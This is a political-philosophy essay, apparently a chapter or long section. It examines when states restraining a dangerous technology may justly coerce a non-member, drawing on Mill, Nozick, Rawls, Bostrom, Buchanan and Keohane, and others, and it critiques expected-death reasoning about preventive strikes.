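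This does not excuse Bangladesh from every duty of fairness. As Hart observed, people owe their share to those who have cooperated, and some of the states restraining themselves are poor countries that did little to cause the warming. A holdout still has a duty to these countries, even if other cooperating states have bad records.

Being first to develop a technology usually wrongs nobody, but it affects how much each state gives up by agreeing to stop. A country that stops after building powerful systems may go on using them, while a latecomer has to forgo them. If the leaders keep the profits from their systems, they cannot fairly ask the latecomer for a sacrifice that is equal only on paper. They could ask it to give up less, or give it access to the benefits. If the leaders' development had put everyone at serious risk, ending that risk would be no more of a favour than a factory owner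 ceasing to pollute a river.

### Which holdouts owe anything

The principle applies most clearly to a free rider that thinks the good is worth contributing its fair share, knows that other states are providing it, and still refuses to contribute. A state that stays out because it does not trust the others has a better excuse at first. Once most of them have restrained themselves for some time, it can no longer say that its contribution would probably be wasted.

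Lefkowitz thinks an honest holdout owes nothing, however foolish its judgement, because it would be content to see the members' scheme collapse and so does not exploit them. He adds that if its view seems deeply unreasonable, others may suspect it of lying to avoid contributing, and that it then matters who has the burden of proof, especially if they want to use coercion. That burden should fall on the members, since they propose to use force. On Klosko's and Cullity's accounts, some honest holdouts would still owe a contribution, but only if the good is in fact worth the sacrifice and the share is fair. If experts still dispute a technology's dangers, these accounts might justify asking a state for a modest contribution, but would hardly justify forcing it to give the technology up.

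The principle of fair play applies least to a state that destroys a weakest-link good, because that state receives no benefit for which it could owe anything. Cullity notes that when people fail to produce a good at all, nobody is free riding, though there may be a free-rider problem.

A holdout might still profit from the members' restraint by overtaking them while they pause. The members would then have reason to resent the holdout, and perhaps to stop pausing. But they did not restrain themselves to give anyone a lead, and they would hardly be satisfied if the holdout paid them for that lead and continued the paused activity.

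The members want the dangerous work to stop. Lefkowitz's leniency towards honest holdouts has an exception that fits this aim better. If failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights, it is wrong whatever the holdout believes and whether or not it benefits. But the duty then comes from those rights, so the members don't need to claim that the holdout is in their debt.

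## Does danger to others remove the need for consent?

A state that runs a leaky laboratory for lethal viruses puts other countries at risk, while one that refuses to pay for vaccines abroad fails to help them. To justify closing the laboratory, other governments need not show that the state agreed to a rule, would gain from it or owes them anything, because their own people never agreed to the risk.

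A state can fail to contribute to a common effort and endanger others at the same time. Governments usually describe a country that will not cut its emissions as failing to contribute, but the emissions from its power stations also warm other countries. A state can also endanger foreigners without doing anything dangerous itself, by letting a private company run a hazardous laboratory.

### The harm principle

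In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". He counted risk as well as actual damage as grounds for this. He thought society should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even if nobody has been hurt.

Mill was more cautious about punishing people for failing to help. He allowed society to compel some helpful acts, such as giving evidence in court or sharing in the common defence. But he thought people should normally be answerable for the harm they do, and only in exceptional cases for harm they fail to prevent.

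Mill also denied that every harm justifies interference. Someone who wins a competition for a job harms the losers, but they have no right to be spared the disappointment. Members of a regime therefore cannot invoke Mill merely because a holdout's technology would take business from their companies.

Mill's own use of the harm principle shows a risk in applying it to states. He excluded what he called backward societies, which he thought a despot could rightly rule for their own improvement. He had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and the principle gave no protection to the Indians the company governed, because Europeans decided who was advanced enough to deserve it.

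Every state also exposes others to some danger. Its airliners fly over foreign cities and its tankers pass foreign beaches. If any risk of death justified force, states could force one another to stop almost everything. The legal theorist George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that people should be liable for accidents when they impose greater risks on others than others impose on them. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, while a man who keeps a tiger exposes his neighbours to a risk they do not impose on him. On this view, members that run dangerous laboratories cannot complain when a holdout opens one just like theirs, unless they are ready to close their own.

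### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick, who thought that a state may do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, still allowed force against people who had never accepted anyone's rule. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate, but a few "independents" hire nobody and punish wrongdoers themselves. Their methods may be unreliable, so they may punish innocent clients of the agency. Nozick argues that the agency may forbid them to use risky methods on its clients, even though a particular independent might have punished the right person.

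The agency must compensate the independents for the disadvantage this causes them. Nozick compares them to a person with epilepsy. Others may forbid him to drive, although he might never have had an accident. But driving is an ordinary activity that people depend on, so those who become safer must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on other people, because the ban does not put him at a disadvantage. The agency will usually find it cheapest to compensate the independents by protecting them too.

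Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others and compensate them for any harm afterwards. He objected that potential victims would live in fear even if they were sure of compensation, and that nobody can compensate the dead. A global catastrophe might leave nobody alive to pay or receive compensation.

If the members of a regime are like the agency and a holdout is like an independent, the members may forbid its dangerous project without its consent, but they must compensate it for the disadvantage. If nobody may use the technology, the holdout is no worse off than anyone else, so the members owe it little. If they keep using the technology, they would have to share its benefits, such as electricity or medicines. A government that starts a dangerous project only to be paid for stopping has a much weaker claim. Nozick discusses a neighbour who plans an ugly building just to sell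 his promise not to build it, and thinks such a person may not charge whatever the victims would pay. As usual, members would find it hard to prove the government's motive.

Nozick's argument permits members to coerce non-members but gives them very little authority. The dominant protection agency may stop independents from using risky methods on its clients, but it may not make the independents join or pay dues. Nozick thought that everyone has the same right to resist unreliable methods, and that the agency differs only in being strong enough to act on its own judgement. No group of states is dominant in this way. Two groups may each judge the other's laboratories unsafe, and both may have nuclear weapons.

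He also discussed attacks on neighbours who might become dangerous later. He suggested that people should not forbid an act if it will do harm only when someone makes a further decision to do wrong. This would protect a state that builds up an arsenal it may never use, but not a laboratory from which a virus could escape, because an escape needs no further decision.

### Duties that bind without consent

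Some philosophers think people can have a duty to help even if they endanger no one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls relied less on fair play than on a natural duty of justice, which people have regardless of what they have agreed to or accepted. It requires them to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help set up just institutions where there are none, at least when the burden on them is small.

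Simmons questioned what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagined an institute for the advancement of philosophers that demands dues from a philosopher who never joined. Even if the institute is perfectly just, he owes it nothing. Jeremy Waldron replied in 1993 that an institution can apply to people because it has to settle conflicts among them. This reply suits a global danger such as a pandemic, which can reach any country. But a country that hoped to build its economy on a technology would lose a great deal by giving it up, so it could claim that Rawls's limit on cost excuses it.

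Christopher Wellman argued in 1996 that a state's right to coerce its citizens rests on the duty to rescue. A woman who takes a stranger's car to drive a dying man to hospital does no wrong, even without the owner's permission, if she has no other way to save him and the owner loses little. Similarly, Wellman argued, everyone would be in danger of violence without a state, and each citizen's compliance helps to rescue the others without requiring an unreasonable sacrifice. On his view, the state may therefore coerce a citizen for the sake of others, even if he would rather live without it.

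Between states, this argument could apply even to a holdout that endangers nobody. If one country had the only supply of a mineral needed for a vaccine, others might be permitted to take some of it during an epidemic and pay afterwards. The sceptic in the ten-state example could not object merely that it would lose by helping, but it could object that the loss was unreasonably large or that there was no emergency. Similarly, the owner of the car may keep his keys if the passenger has only a minor complaint. Governments will disagree about whether there is an emergency.

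Wellman later argued that citizens also have a duty to obey, because each should do a fair share of the rescue. Simmons answered that a duty to help in occasional emergencies does not become a lifelong duty to obey. For the same reason, a right to rescue would not easily justify a regime that needs permanent inspections.

### Eighty million expected deaths

If members may stop a state from imposing a serious risk, they need a way to decide how serious a risk must be to justify force. An obvious method is to calculate each disaster's expected deaths by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill.

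Suppose a holdout's project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Members could destroy it with a strike that has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that would kill 100 million, which amounts to 2 million expected deaths. On these figures, the strike looks like an easy choice.

The strike would still look worthwhile if the project were far safer. It breaks even at a 0.025 per cent (1 in 4,000) chance of catastrophe, because that chance multiplied by 8 billion equals 2 million. If the strike works only half the time, the break-even risk doubles to 0.05 per cent. Other assumptions change the break-even risk more.

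| What members assume | Risk at which the strike breaks even |
|---|---|
| The strike surely removes the danger | 0.025% |
| It works half the time | 0.05% |
| It surely works, but the project also has a 10% chance of saving 50 million lives | 0.0875% |
| It surely works, but the holdout would accept inspections that remove nine-tenths of the danger | 0.25% |
| It works half the time, and the chance of war is 20% | 0.5% |

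All these figures are alarmingly low, because nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 4,000 for something that has never happened. Experts' estimates may differ a thousandfold, as they do over advanced AI. Two governments can therefore multiply correctly and still disagree about whether a strike would save lives. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent will think that the strike saves forty times as many people as it kills. One that puts it at 0.001 per cent expects the project to kill 80,000 people, and will think that the strike kills twenty-five times as many people as it saves.

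The problem is worse if each state may act on its own estimate. Suppose the true risk is 0.005 per cent, a fifth of the lowest break-even figure, so no state should strike. Suppose also that ten governments are able to strike, and each has a 10 per cent chance of overestimating the risk at least fivefold. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is about 65 per cent. The government with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the risk. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

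By the same calculation, the holdout may strike the members' own laboratories if it thinks they have a 1 in 4,000 chance of destroying the world. Knowing that the members reason this way also gives it a motive to hide its project, move it under a mountain or attack first. A rule that allowed strikes at the break-even point would therefore raise the chance of war above the 2 per cent that the members began with.

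### What members should have to show

Most of the restrictions that moral and legal traditions place on preventive force make more sense when the estimates of harm are in doubt. They can seem excessive when compared with 80 million expected deaths.

Members need evidence that people without a stake in the dispute would accept. Even excellent scientists can be confidently wrong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Governments that want a war can make other errors as well. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, and found neither an active nuclear programme nor stocks of chemical or biological weapons. *The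 Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) predicted that this failure would make it very hard to win agreement to another such war. A false alarm therefore does damage beyond the war it causes, because other governments may not believe the next warning even if it is true.

Members should normally wait until the danger is imminent, or until they are about to lose their last good chance to prevent it. Waiting gives them time to learn more, but it may make action harder. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but stopping Germany had become harder. If a project cannot cause a catastrophe for two years and a strike would work just as well next year, members have no reason to strike now. If the holdout is about to copy a pathogen and send the copies to secret sites, the last good chance may come long before anyone is in immediate danger.

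Under the necessity requirement, members must compare force with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. In the table, inspections that remove nine-tenths of the danger raise the break-even risk tenfold. Some holdouts may need only reassurance. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. A state in that position might stop if it could verify that its rivals had stopped.

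Proportionality limits the harm that members may do even when force is necessary. The expected-deaths sum includes everyone, but the people nearest the target barely affect the result. If the strike were certain to kill a thousand of the laboratory's neighbours, the break-even risk would rise only from 0.025 to 0.0250125 per cent. Yet those neighbours have threatened nobody, and many people think it is worse to kill them than to let a similar number of people die elsewhere. On that view, the expected benefit must exceed the harm by a wide margin, and members must accept burdens and risks of their own to spare bystanders.

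Compensation matters because, as Nozick argued, members may be forbidding something that would have turned out harmless. Having to pay also gives members a reason to check their estimates of the danger. Most of the money should go to the people who lose homes, relatives or work, since a government that knowingly put the world in danger has little claim to it.

A trade penalty does not have to meet all these conditions as fully as a military strike does. The penalty is unlikely to start a world war, and members can lift it if they discover a mistake. Moderate evidence of danger might justify a ban on selling equipment to the holdout, while only very strong evidence could justify bombing its laboratory.

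### Accountability before and after a war

Governments that want to use force will readily claim to have met these conditions, so someone else has to check. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a procedure for this during the US occupation of Iraq. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they defined preventive force as military action against harmful acts that are neither under way nor imminent. They argued that it could be justified to protect the basic human rights of people anywhere, but only within institutions that held both its supporters and its opponents accountable.

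Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a state that wants to act preventively first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body investigate afterwards whether its claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. If the war was unjustified, the state faces penalties and loses much of its control over any territory it occupies. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a powerful state place assets in escrow beforehand so that it can't refuse to pay, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, which would prevent the state from vetoing the findings because procedural votes are not subject to the veto.

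States that opposed the action are also accountable for what they said, and may face sanctions of their own if the investigators find that the danger was real. States that took no part might have to help pay for reconstruction. If the Council blocks a proposal, its supporters can take the case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after the war.

The philosopher Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a state must make itself liable to attack before anyone may attack it, and that a state only expected to commit aggression has not yet done so. Buchanan later replied that preventive force can be a form of self-defence against those "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". Criminal law similarly punishes people who conspire to murder before they carry it out. Buchanan's reply works better for an unsafe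 laboratory than for a government with hostile plans, because the laboratory is already exposing people to danger. But this reply does not make the soldiers and civilians who stand in the way any more responsible for that danger.

Other critics accept that prevention could be justified in principle, but doubt that any institution could keep it within bounds. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reviews their arguments. David Luban feared that a general rule permitting preventive war would produce too many wars, and pointed out that the proposed institutions did not exist. Richard Tuck thought that such institutions could restrain powerful states only if they were close to a world sovereign. Others objected that the democratic coalition would give some states special rights to govern the rest. The coalition would also remove the safeguard provided by the Security Council's veto,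 which one writer quoted by Buchanan and Keohane compared to a fuse because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are sharply opposed.

Buchanan answered that fears about bad precedents justify caution but do not prove that preventive war is always wrong. He thought that strong states would submit to the procedure because they need credibility and allies, and that weak states would support it to restrain the strong. The philosopher Henry Shue, who was otherwise critical, thought that such a procedure could reduce the mutual fear of surprise attack. Nobody has tested either prediction. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane later proposed a looser, informal system for drone strikes, in which states would publicly justify particular strikes and an ombudsperson would investigate abuses. They hoped that it would make a formal system easier to accept.

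Banta adds that the debate has neglected what happens after a preventive war. People who had not attacked anyone will resent the invasion and have no reason to believe the invader's promise to respect their rights. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq taking place under the accountability scheme, and concludes that such wars would still be dangerously unlikely to do more good than harm. Buchanan and Keohane had acknowledged in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), their reply to Lee, that overthrowing a government carries considerable risks, but argued that their institutions could help to keep a war proportionate. Banta's objection is stronger against wars that replace a government than against the destruction of a single laboratory, provided that the war ends there.

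The scheme has a different weakness when the danger is a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. Investigators could have established whether Iraq had chemical weapons, but they could not tell from the ruins of a laboratory whether it had posed a 1 per cent or a 0.001 per cent chance of killing everyone. At best, they could check whether its safety records matched the attackers' claims and whether the attackers had concealed contrary evidence. Opponents of the strike would be even harder to judge. If they blocked it and the catastrophe happened, nobody would survive to sanction them. But even if the risk really was 1 per cent, there would be a 99 per cent chance that nothing happened and they appeared to have been right.

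As Banta explains, the political theorist Michael Doyle would base the decision on four standards: how many people a threat would kill, how likely it is, whether a response would meet the traditional tests of a just war, and how far each side has respected the law. A high score on one standard may make up for a low score on another. This is sensible for ordinary threats, but a danger to all of humanity scores so high for lethality that the score could outweigh almost any doubt about likelihood. Members would then be relying on the arithmetic of 1 in 4,000 again. A minimum standard of evidence that no number of potential deaths could override would be safer for threats of that size.

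### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom argues that countering such threats may require much more coercive power than the world has now. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting to destroy everything.

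One of Bostrom's examples is a pathogen that a few moderately skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. Every state would then have to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone from making it. Bostrom thinks a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be a delinquent member of the international community. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part.

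Applying the argument from danger to Bostrom's example stretches it a long way. The state in the example is failing to prevent a crime that somebody might commit, in order to protect a freedom that its people value. It is not making the pathogen itself, and most of its citizens have no wish to. Its failure could still be a serious wrong if the pathogen were real and surveillance were the only defence. But Bostrom says only that other states would have grounds for complaint, which is weaker than a right to use force. Before using force, members of the regime would have to show that a less oppressive measure, such as strict control of the machines that make DNA, would not be enough.

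Bostrom's critics mostly dispute how often surveillance would be the only defence. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume that technological development will continue. The small number of such people is less reassuring for a pathogen that one person could release than for most weapons, and Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from such easily used technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

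The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks governments could do more to find the black balls before anyone draws them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can spot dangerous branches early. He also warns that repression may create the kind of people Bostrom fears. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence about terrorists, but if the effect is real, forcing a free country to watch all its citizens could increase the danger the surveillance was meant to remove. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals. If the map worked, members could also use it to judge what a holdout's project might do, instead of relying on rival guesses.

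Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall judgement on whether the world should build stronger surveillance and global government. He acknowledges that both could help despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. The expected-deaths sum omits this last danger, since a permanent tyranny need not kill many people.

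Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that negotiations with holdouts can last for decades, while a new discovery might leave only days to respond. This is a good reason for building institutions before an emergency, but a much weaker one for using force before one. It also doesn't settle who should control the force. Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone else would in theory be enough. People living under those measures would be safer from a black ball but would have no protection from the superpower.

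## Which institution could rightly coerce outsiders?

A superpower may be right that a foreign laboratory is dangerous and still lack the authority to close it. Within a country, a man may not break into his neighbour's house and take the television, even if the neighbour owes him money. He has to go to court, because he may be wrong about the debt and because other people with claims would start breaking in too.

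States have no court to settle their disputes unless both sides accept one. If every state with a good argument for coercion could act on it, rival coalitions might impose conflicting safety rules on the same holdout. The power to coerce also remains after the original dispute ends, so a body that can freeze one country's money over a virus can later freeze another's over something else. The regime's members therefore need to show why they in particular may act.

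A hypothetical case makes the theories easier to compare. Forty states agree to close every laboratory that works on the most lethal viruses, except for four licensed ones, all on the territory of founding members. One democracy with such a laboratory refuses to join. The founders did not invite it to the negotiations. Its government believes the laboratory is safe and wants to use it to develop vaccines against local diseases. Most outside experts think a virus is more likely to escape there than from the licensed laboratories, but they disagree about how much more likely. The forty states want to ban exports of laboratory equipment to the holdout and freeze its government's foreign assets until it closes the laboratory.

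### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) proposes a test of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Security Council. It defines legitimacy as a right to rule. An institution with this right may make rules and penalize violations, and those the rules are addressed to have some moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a rule is mistaken.

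Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane do not require an institution to be just in order to be legitimate, because people disagree too much about what global justice demands and nobody could make the world more just without effective institutions. They also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto and because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. They consider it unrealistic to require a worldwide democracy, because there is no global public that debates common problems and accepts common decisions.

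"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" sets a standard that requires the ongoing consent of democratic states, minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit, institutional integrity, and enough openness for people to check and contest what the institution does. This standard mainly concerns members, since the paper assumes that an institution's major actions need the consent of states and notes that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. An institution that meets the standard has therefore earned its members' support, but it needs a further justification for freezing an outsider's money.

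Consent must be ongoing, so democracies need a way to withdraw it, perhaps when a treaty comes up for renewal. But Buchanan and Keohane do not think every democracy must agree. They do not think an institution becomes illegitimate because a few states isolate themselves, as Switzerland did by staying out of the UN until 2002. Nor would an institution that restrains unjust wars lose its legitimacy merely because a democracy waging one opposed it. Nobody punished Switzerland for staying out, whereas the warring democracy's treatment of foreigners gives others a reason to restrain it. The holdout resembles the warring democracy if the experts are right about the laboratory, but if it had no laboratory it would resemble Switzerland, and the forty should leave it alone.

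Minimal moral acceptability means an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as subsistence, physical security and freedom from slavery. A regime could treat its members' citizens well and still starve an outsider's population, so a regime that coerces outsiders must respect their rights too. If the equipment ban also kept diagnostic machines out of the holdout's hospitals and patients died as a result, the forty would fail this part of the test.

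Comparative benefit means that the institution provides goods that states could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better. A holdout can fairly ask the forty to measure only what coercing it would add, not everything their regime achieves. Coercion would add a lot if the holdout's laboratory accounts for most of the remaining danger, but little if thirty similar laboratories operate in other non-member states. But the holdout cannot win just by showing that it would lose its vaccines, because Buchanan and Keohane think an institution can have the right to rule people whose interests it does not serve.

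An institution lacks integrity if its conduct differs flagrantly from its professed aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The forty would similarly lack integrity if they punished this holdout but ignored an equally unsafe laboratory in an ally's territory.

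The requirement of openness would probably help the holdout most. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people, as the World Bank has been to its largest donors. They therefore want outside critics to be able to challenge an institution's goals and whom it answers to. The institution must publicly justify its most important policies and release the information critics need. If it refuses, critics may suspect the worst, as a buyer might when a used-car dealer won't let a mechanic look at the engine.

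The forty might have a good reason for secrecy, since an inspector's report could teach somebody how to make a virus. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, and scientists from neutral countries could perhaps read the secret parts. But the power to criticise an institution is much weaker than the power to stop it, so the holdout might persuade most of the world's newspapers and still have its money frozen.

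Buchanan and Keohane treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so an institution that is weak on one may still be legitimate. Five years later, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they applied this standard to the Security Council. It negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. They nevertheless judged it legitimate, largely because studies had found that its peacekeeping works and because forces under its command had not systematically committed serious abuses.

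States can sensibly let an institution's benefits excuse flaws such as secrecy when they decide whether to keep it. Doing the same when deciding whether it may coerce an outsider is riskier, because the benefits may go to members while the outsider suffers from the institution's mistakes. An institution should have to meet a minimum standard on every criterion before it coerces anyone.

### Is a useful institution enough?

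In a draft conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objected that Buchanan and Keohane judge institutions too much by their function. He argued that they treat institutions as suppliers of benefits and the influence of powerful states as an anomaly, although such states usually write the rules. He also argued that they mistake political disagreements for gaps in knowledge and neglect the question of who is subject to an institution's authority.

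Better data might settle how often viruses escape from the holdout's laboratory, but not how much risk a country may impose on foreigners to protect its own children from disease, or why the founders should keep all four licences. Karlsson Schaffer is a little unfair to Buchanan and Keohane, who expected moral disagreement to last and acknowledged the complaint that rich countries dominate these institutions. But their remedy is mainly informed discussion, which does not protect a holdout from members who hear its objections and then do as they planned.

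In *Just International Normative Structure*, Choe pointed out that a poor country borrowing from the World Bank has little of the protection that laws against predatory lending and discrimination give a poor client of an American bank. Choe argued that Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not directly require fair dealing or an impartial review of decisions, and proposed making legitimacy depend on due process and formal equality.

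### Obeying those who judge better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on the service it provides to those who obey. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, explains the two conditions of this "service conception". First, following the authority's directions must help you act on the reasons you already have better than following your own judgement would. Second, the matter must be one in which acting well is more important than deciding for yourself. A pharmacist can have such authority over a patient's dose, because the patient already wants to recover and the pharmacist knows more. He has no authority over whom she marries, even if he would choose better, because it is more important that she decide for herself.

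The holdout already has a strong reason not to expose foreigners to a deadly virus. It might act on that reason better by following the forty's safety rules, because their inspectors have seen many laboratories, while its own ministers rely on scientists whose jobs depend on this one. If so, on Raz's account it has a duty to obey those rules even though it never agreed to them. That duty would not entitle the forty to decide whether the country should have a vaccine industry, since a people may reasonably care about making that choice itself.

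Lefkowitz uses Raz's conception to defend international law. Politicians generally know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. Even a quite imperfect rule can therefore be a better guide to what they owe foreigners than their own judgement. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane's standard helps to identify such rules. If an institution respects basic rights, keeps to its stated aims and answers its critics, states have reason to believe that it is trying in good faith to find out what justice requires. States owe their obedience to the people they will treat more justly as a result, not to the institution.

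Christiano thought that meeting the standard might give states reason to go along with an institution's tolerable decisions, but would not give the institution the kind of legitimacy that obliges states to comply when they disagree. Lefkowitz replied that their disagreement may itself come from bias, and that bias is the reason for deferring in the first place.

This reply works only if the institution is less biased than the state. Founders that keep the only licensed laboratories have a commercial interest in closing everyone else's, so the holdout may doubt their judgement as well as its own. Even if the holdout had a duty to follow the founders' rules, that would not by itself permit them to use force, just as a pharmacist may not force a patient to take medicine.

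### A say for those under the power

Democratic accounts hold that people subject to power must have a say in how others use it. According to Lefkowitz, Christiano thinks that law is fully legitimate only if the lawmaking process publicly treats people as equals. This requires democracy within a country, where citizens share most of their important concerns. Between states, it usually requires free and fair agreement, because people have such unequal stakes in international decisions and a world parliament might permanently outvote some groups.

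The political theorist Laura Valentini replied that a democracy can account for unequal stakes by giving some people more say than others. She thought, for example, that Bangladeshis have a greater stake in climate policy than the British. Lefkowitz doubts this, because in the long run both peoples need a limit on warming, even if they would choose different limits.

Lefkowitz thinks that before asking about votes, we should ask whether states need common rules to treat one another justly. If they can do so by limiting their dealings, each is free to stay out of a common regime, and forcing it in would be wrong however democratic the regime was. A shared market, for example, is optional. States have a duty to submit to common rules only where they cannot treat one another justly without them. Lefkowitz thinks these are currently mostly the rules against aggression and intervention, and rules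 that make states responsible for harms such as cross-border pollution. The laboratory probably belongs with pollution, because a virus would spread across the border.

On a democratic account, the holdout may have a duty to accept common safety rules, but the forty have not yet produced rules that bind it. They wrote the rules without it, and its citizens would suffer penalties that none of their representatives had discussed. To bind it, the forty would have to reopen the negotiations and give it a real share in the decision. If it refused to take part, the same principle would count against it, because the people across its border have no vote on whether it keeps the laboratory open.

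### When one state may act alone

Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, argues that a single state may act without waiting for an agreement. His republican account follows Kant in holding that law exists to protect freedom, understood as not being subject to another person's will. On this account, a state is a trustee for its citizens and must provide the public goods that their equal freedom requires. If people abroad undermine its ability to do this, it may regulate what they do.

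The state does not have to prove harm. Ganesh compares the foreigners to friends playing football on a highway, who are committing a public nuisance even if, by luck, they hold up no traffic. In 2014 Singapore passed a law that makes companies liable for forest fires abroad that pollute its air, as fires in Indonesia often do. If smoke from a company's land reaches Singapore, the law presumes the company contributed to the pollution unless it proves otherwise.

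Ganesh allows such measures only within limits:

- The measure must protect the freedom of the state's own citizens. It may not promote some other value, even one that every state shares.
- It must burden foreigners no more than necessary, and the state may have to adjust it if their government adopts equivalent protection.
- The state must let an international court hear challenges to the measure.
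- It owes human rights duties to the foreigners over whom it exercises authority.

Kant did not allow states to force one another into a federation. Ganesh argues that a state may be forced into a common legal order to the extent that other states need this to secure their own citizens' freedom, but the only common institution he requires is a court.

A neighbour of the holdout could therefore penalise it without a vote by the forty, provided the laboratory really left the neighbour's citizens dependent on the holdout's choices. The holdout would have to show that the laboratory was safe. But if the holdout's rules protected foreigners as well as the forty's did, the neighbour would have to accept those rules.

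Making the holdout prove its innocence is reasonable when the penalty is a fine or an import ban. Using the same rule to justify military force would be dangerous, because a government can rarely prove that it is not hiding something. On this account, the holdout might also claim a right to penalise the founders, because its citizens depend on the care that the founders take in their four laboratories. Ganesh relies on a court to settle such disputes, but admits that no international court has compulsory jurisdiction over states in general. Even if the neighbour promises to obey a court, it cannot make the holdout appear before one.

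### What could stand in for consent

The forty states excluded the holdout from the negotiations, kept the licences for themselves and named no independent judge. They could not have done this if they had needed the holdout's consent, because a state that can refuse can insist on better terms. If they act without its consent, they can still give it part of the protection that the power to refuse would have provided.

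| What the power to refuse gives a state | Safeguard that partly replaces it | What the forty could do |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to bargain | An open offer of fair terms | Let the holdout join at any time with a founder's rights, including the right to apply for a licence |
| A chance to judge the evidence itself | A hearing | Show it the evidence and consider its answer before imposing penalties |
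| The final word | Independent review | Let a panel that neither side controls suspend the penalties |
| Assurance that others accept the same limits | Equal application to founders | Inspect the four licensed laboratories and penalise any that fail |
| Protection from a deal that makes it worse off | Compensation | Supply the vaccines that it would have developed |
| Freedom to leave | A stated end | Let the penalties lapse after a year unless members renew them, and lift them once the laboratory closes or passes inspection |

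The offer has to come before the penalties. A government that first hears the terms after its money is frozen will reasonably see them as a ransom demand. A fair offer also gives members better evidence about the holdout's motives. If the holdout turns down free vaccines and a chance to host a licensed laboratory, members have less reason to believe that it only wanted to protect its children.

For the hearing, members could adapt a practice that Buchanan and Keohane recommend from domestic administration, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites objections before it decides. The forty could publish their case against the laboratory, invite the holdout's objections, and answer them in writing before deciding.

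An independent reviewer is harder to find. Buchanan and Keohane advise against letting the International Court of Justice review the Security Council's decisions, because they think the court is too weak, would become more political, and would probably not dare to overrule a united Council. A panel for one regime might have an easier task. Each side could name one member, and those two could choose a third from a country with no such laboratory. The panel would still depend on the forty to obey its rulings, so they should promise in advance to unfreeze the money if it rules against them.

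Founding states are likely to resist equal application of the rules more than any other requirement. Buchanan and Keohane discuss a proposed "concert of democracies" that could have authorised force against other states, although its draft treaty obliged members not to use force against one another, so the states that wrote the rules would have exempted themselves from the penalty. The forty can expect to be accused of the same thing unless their own laboratories face the same inspections and sanctions as the holdout's.

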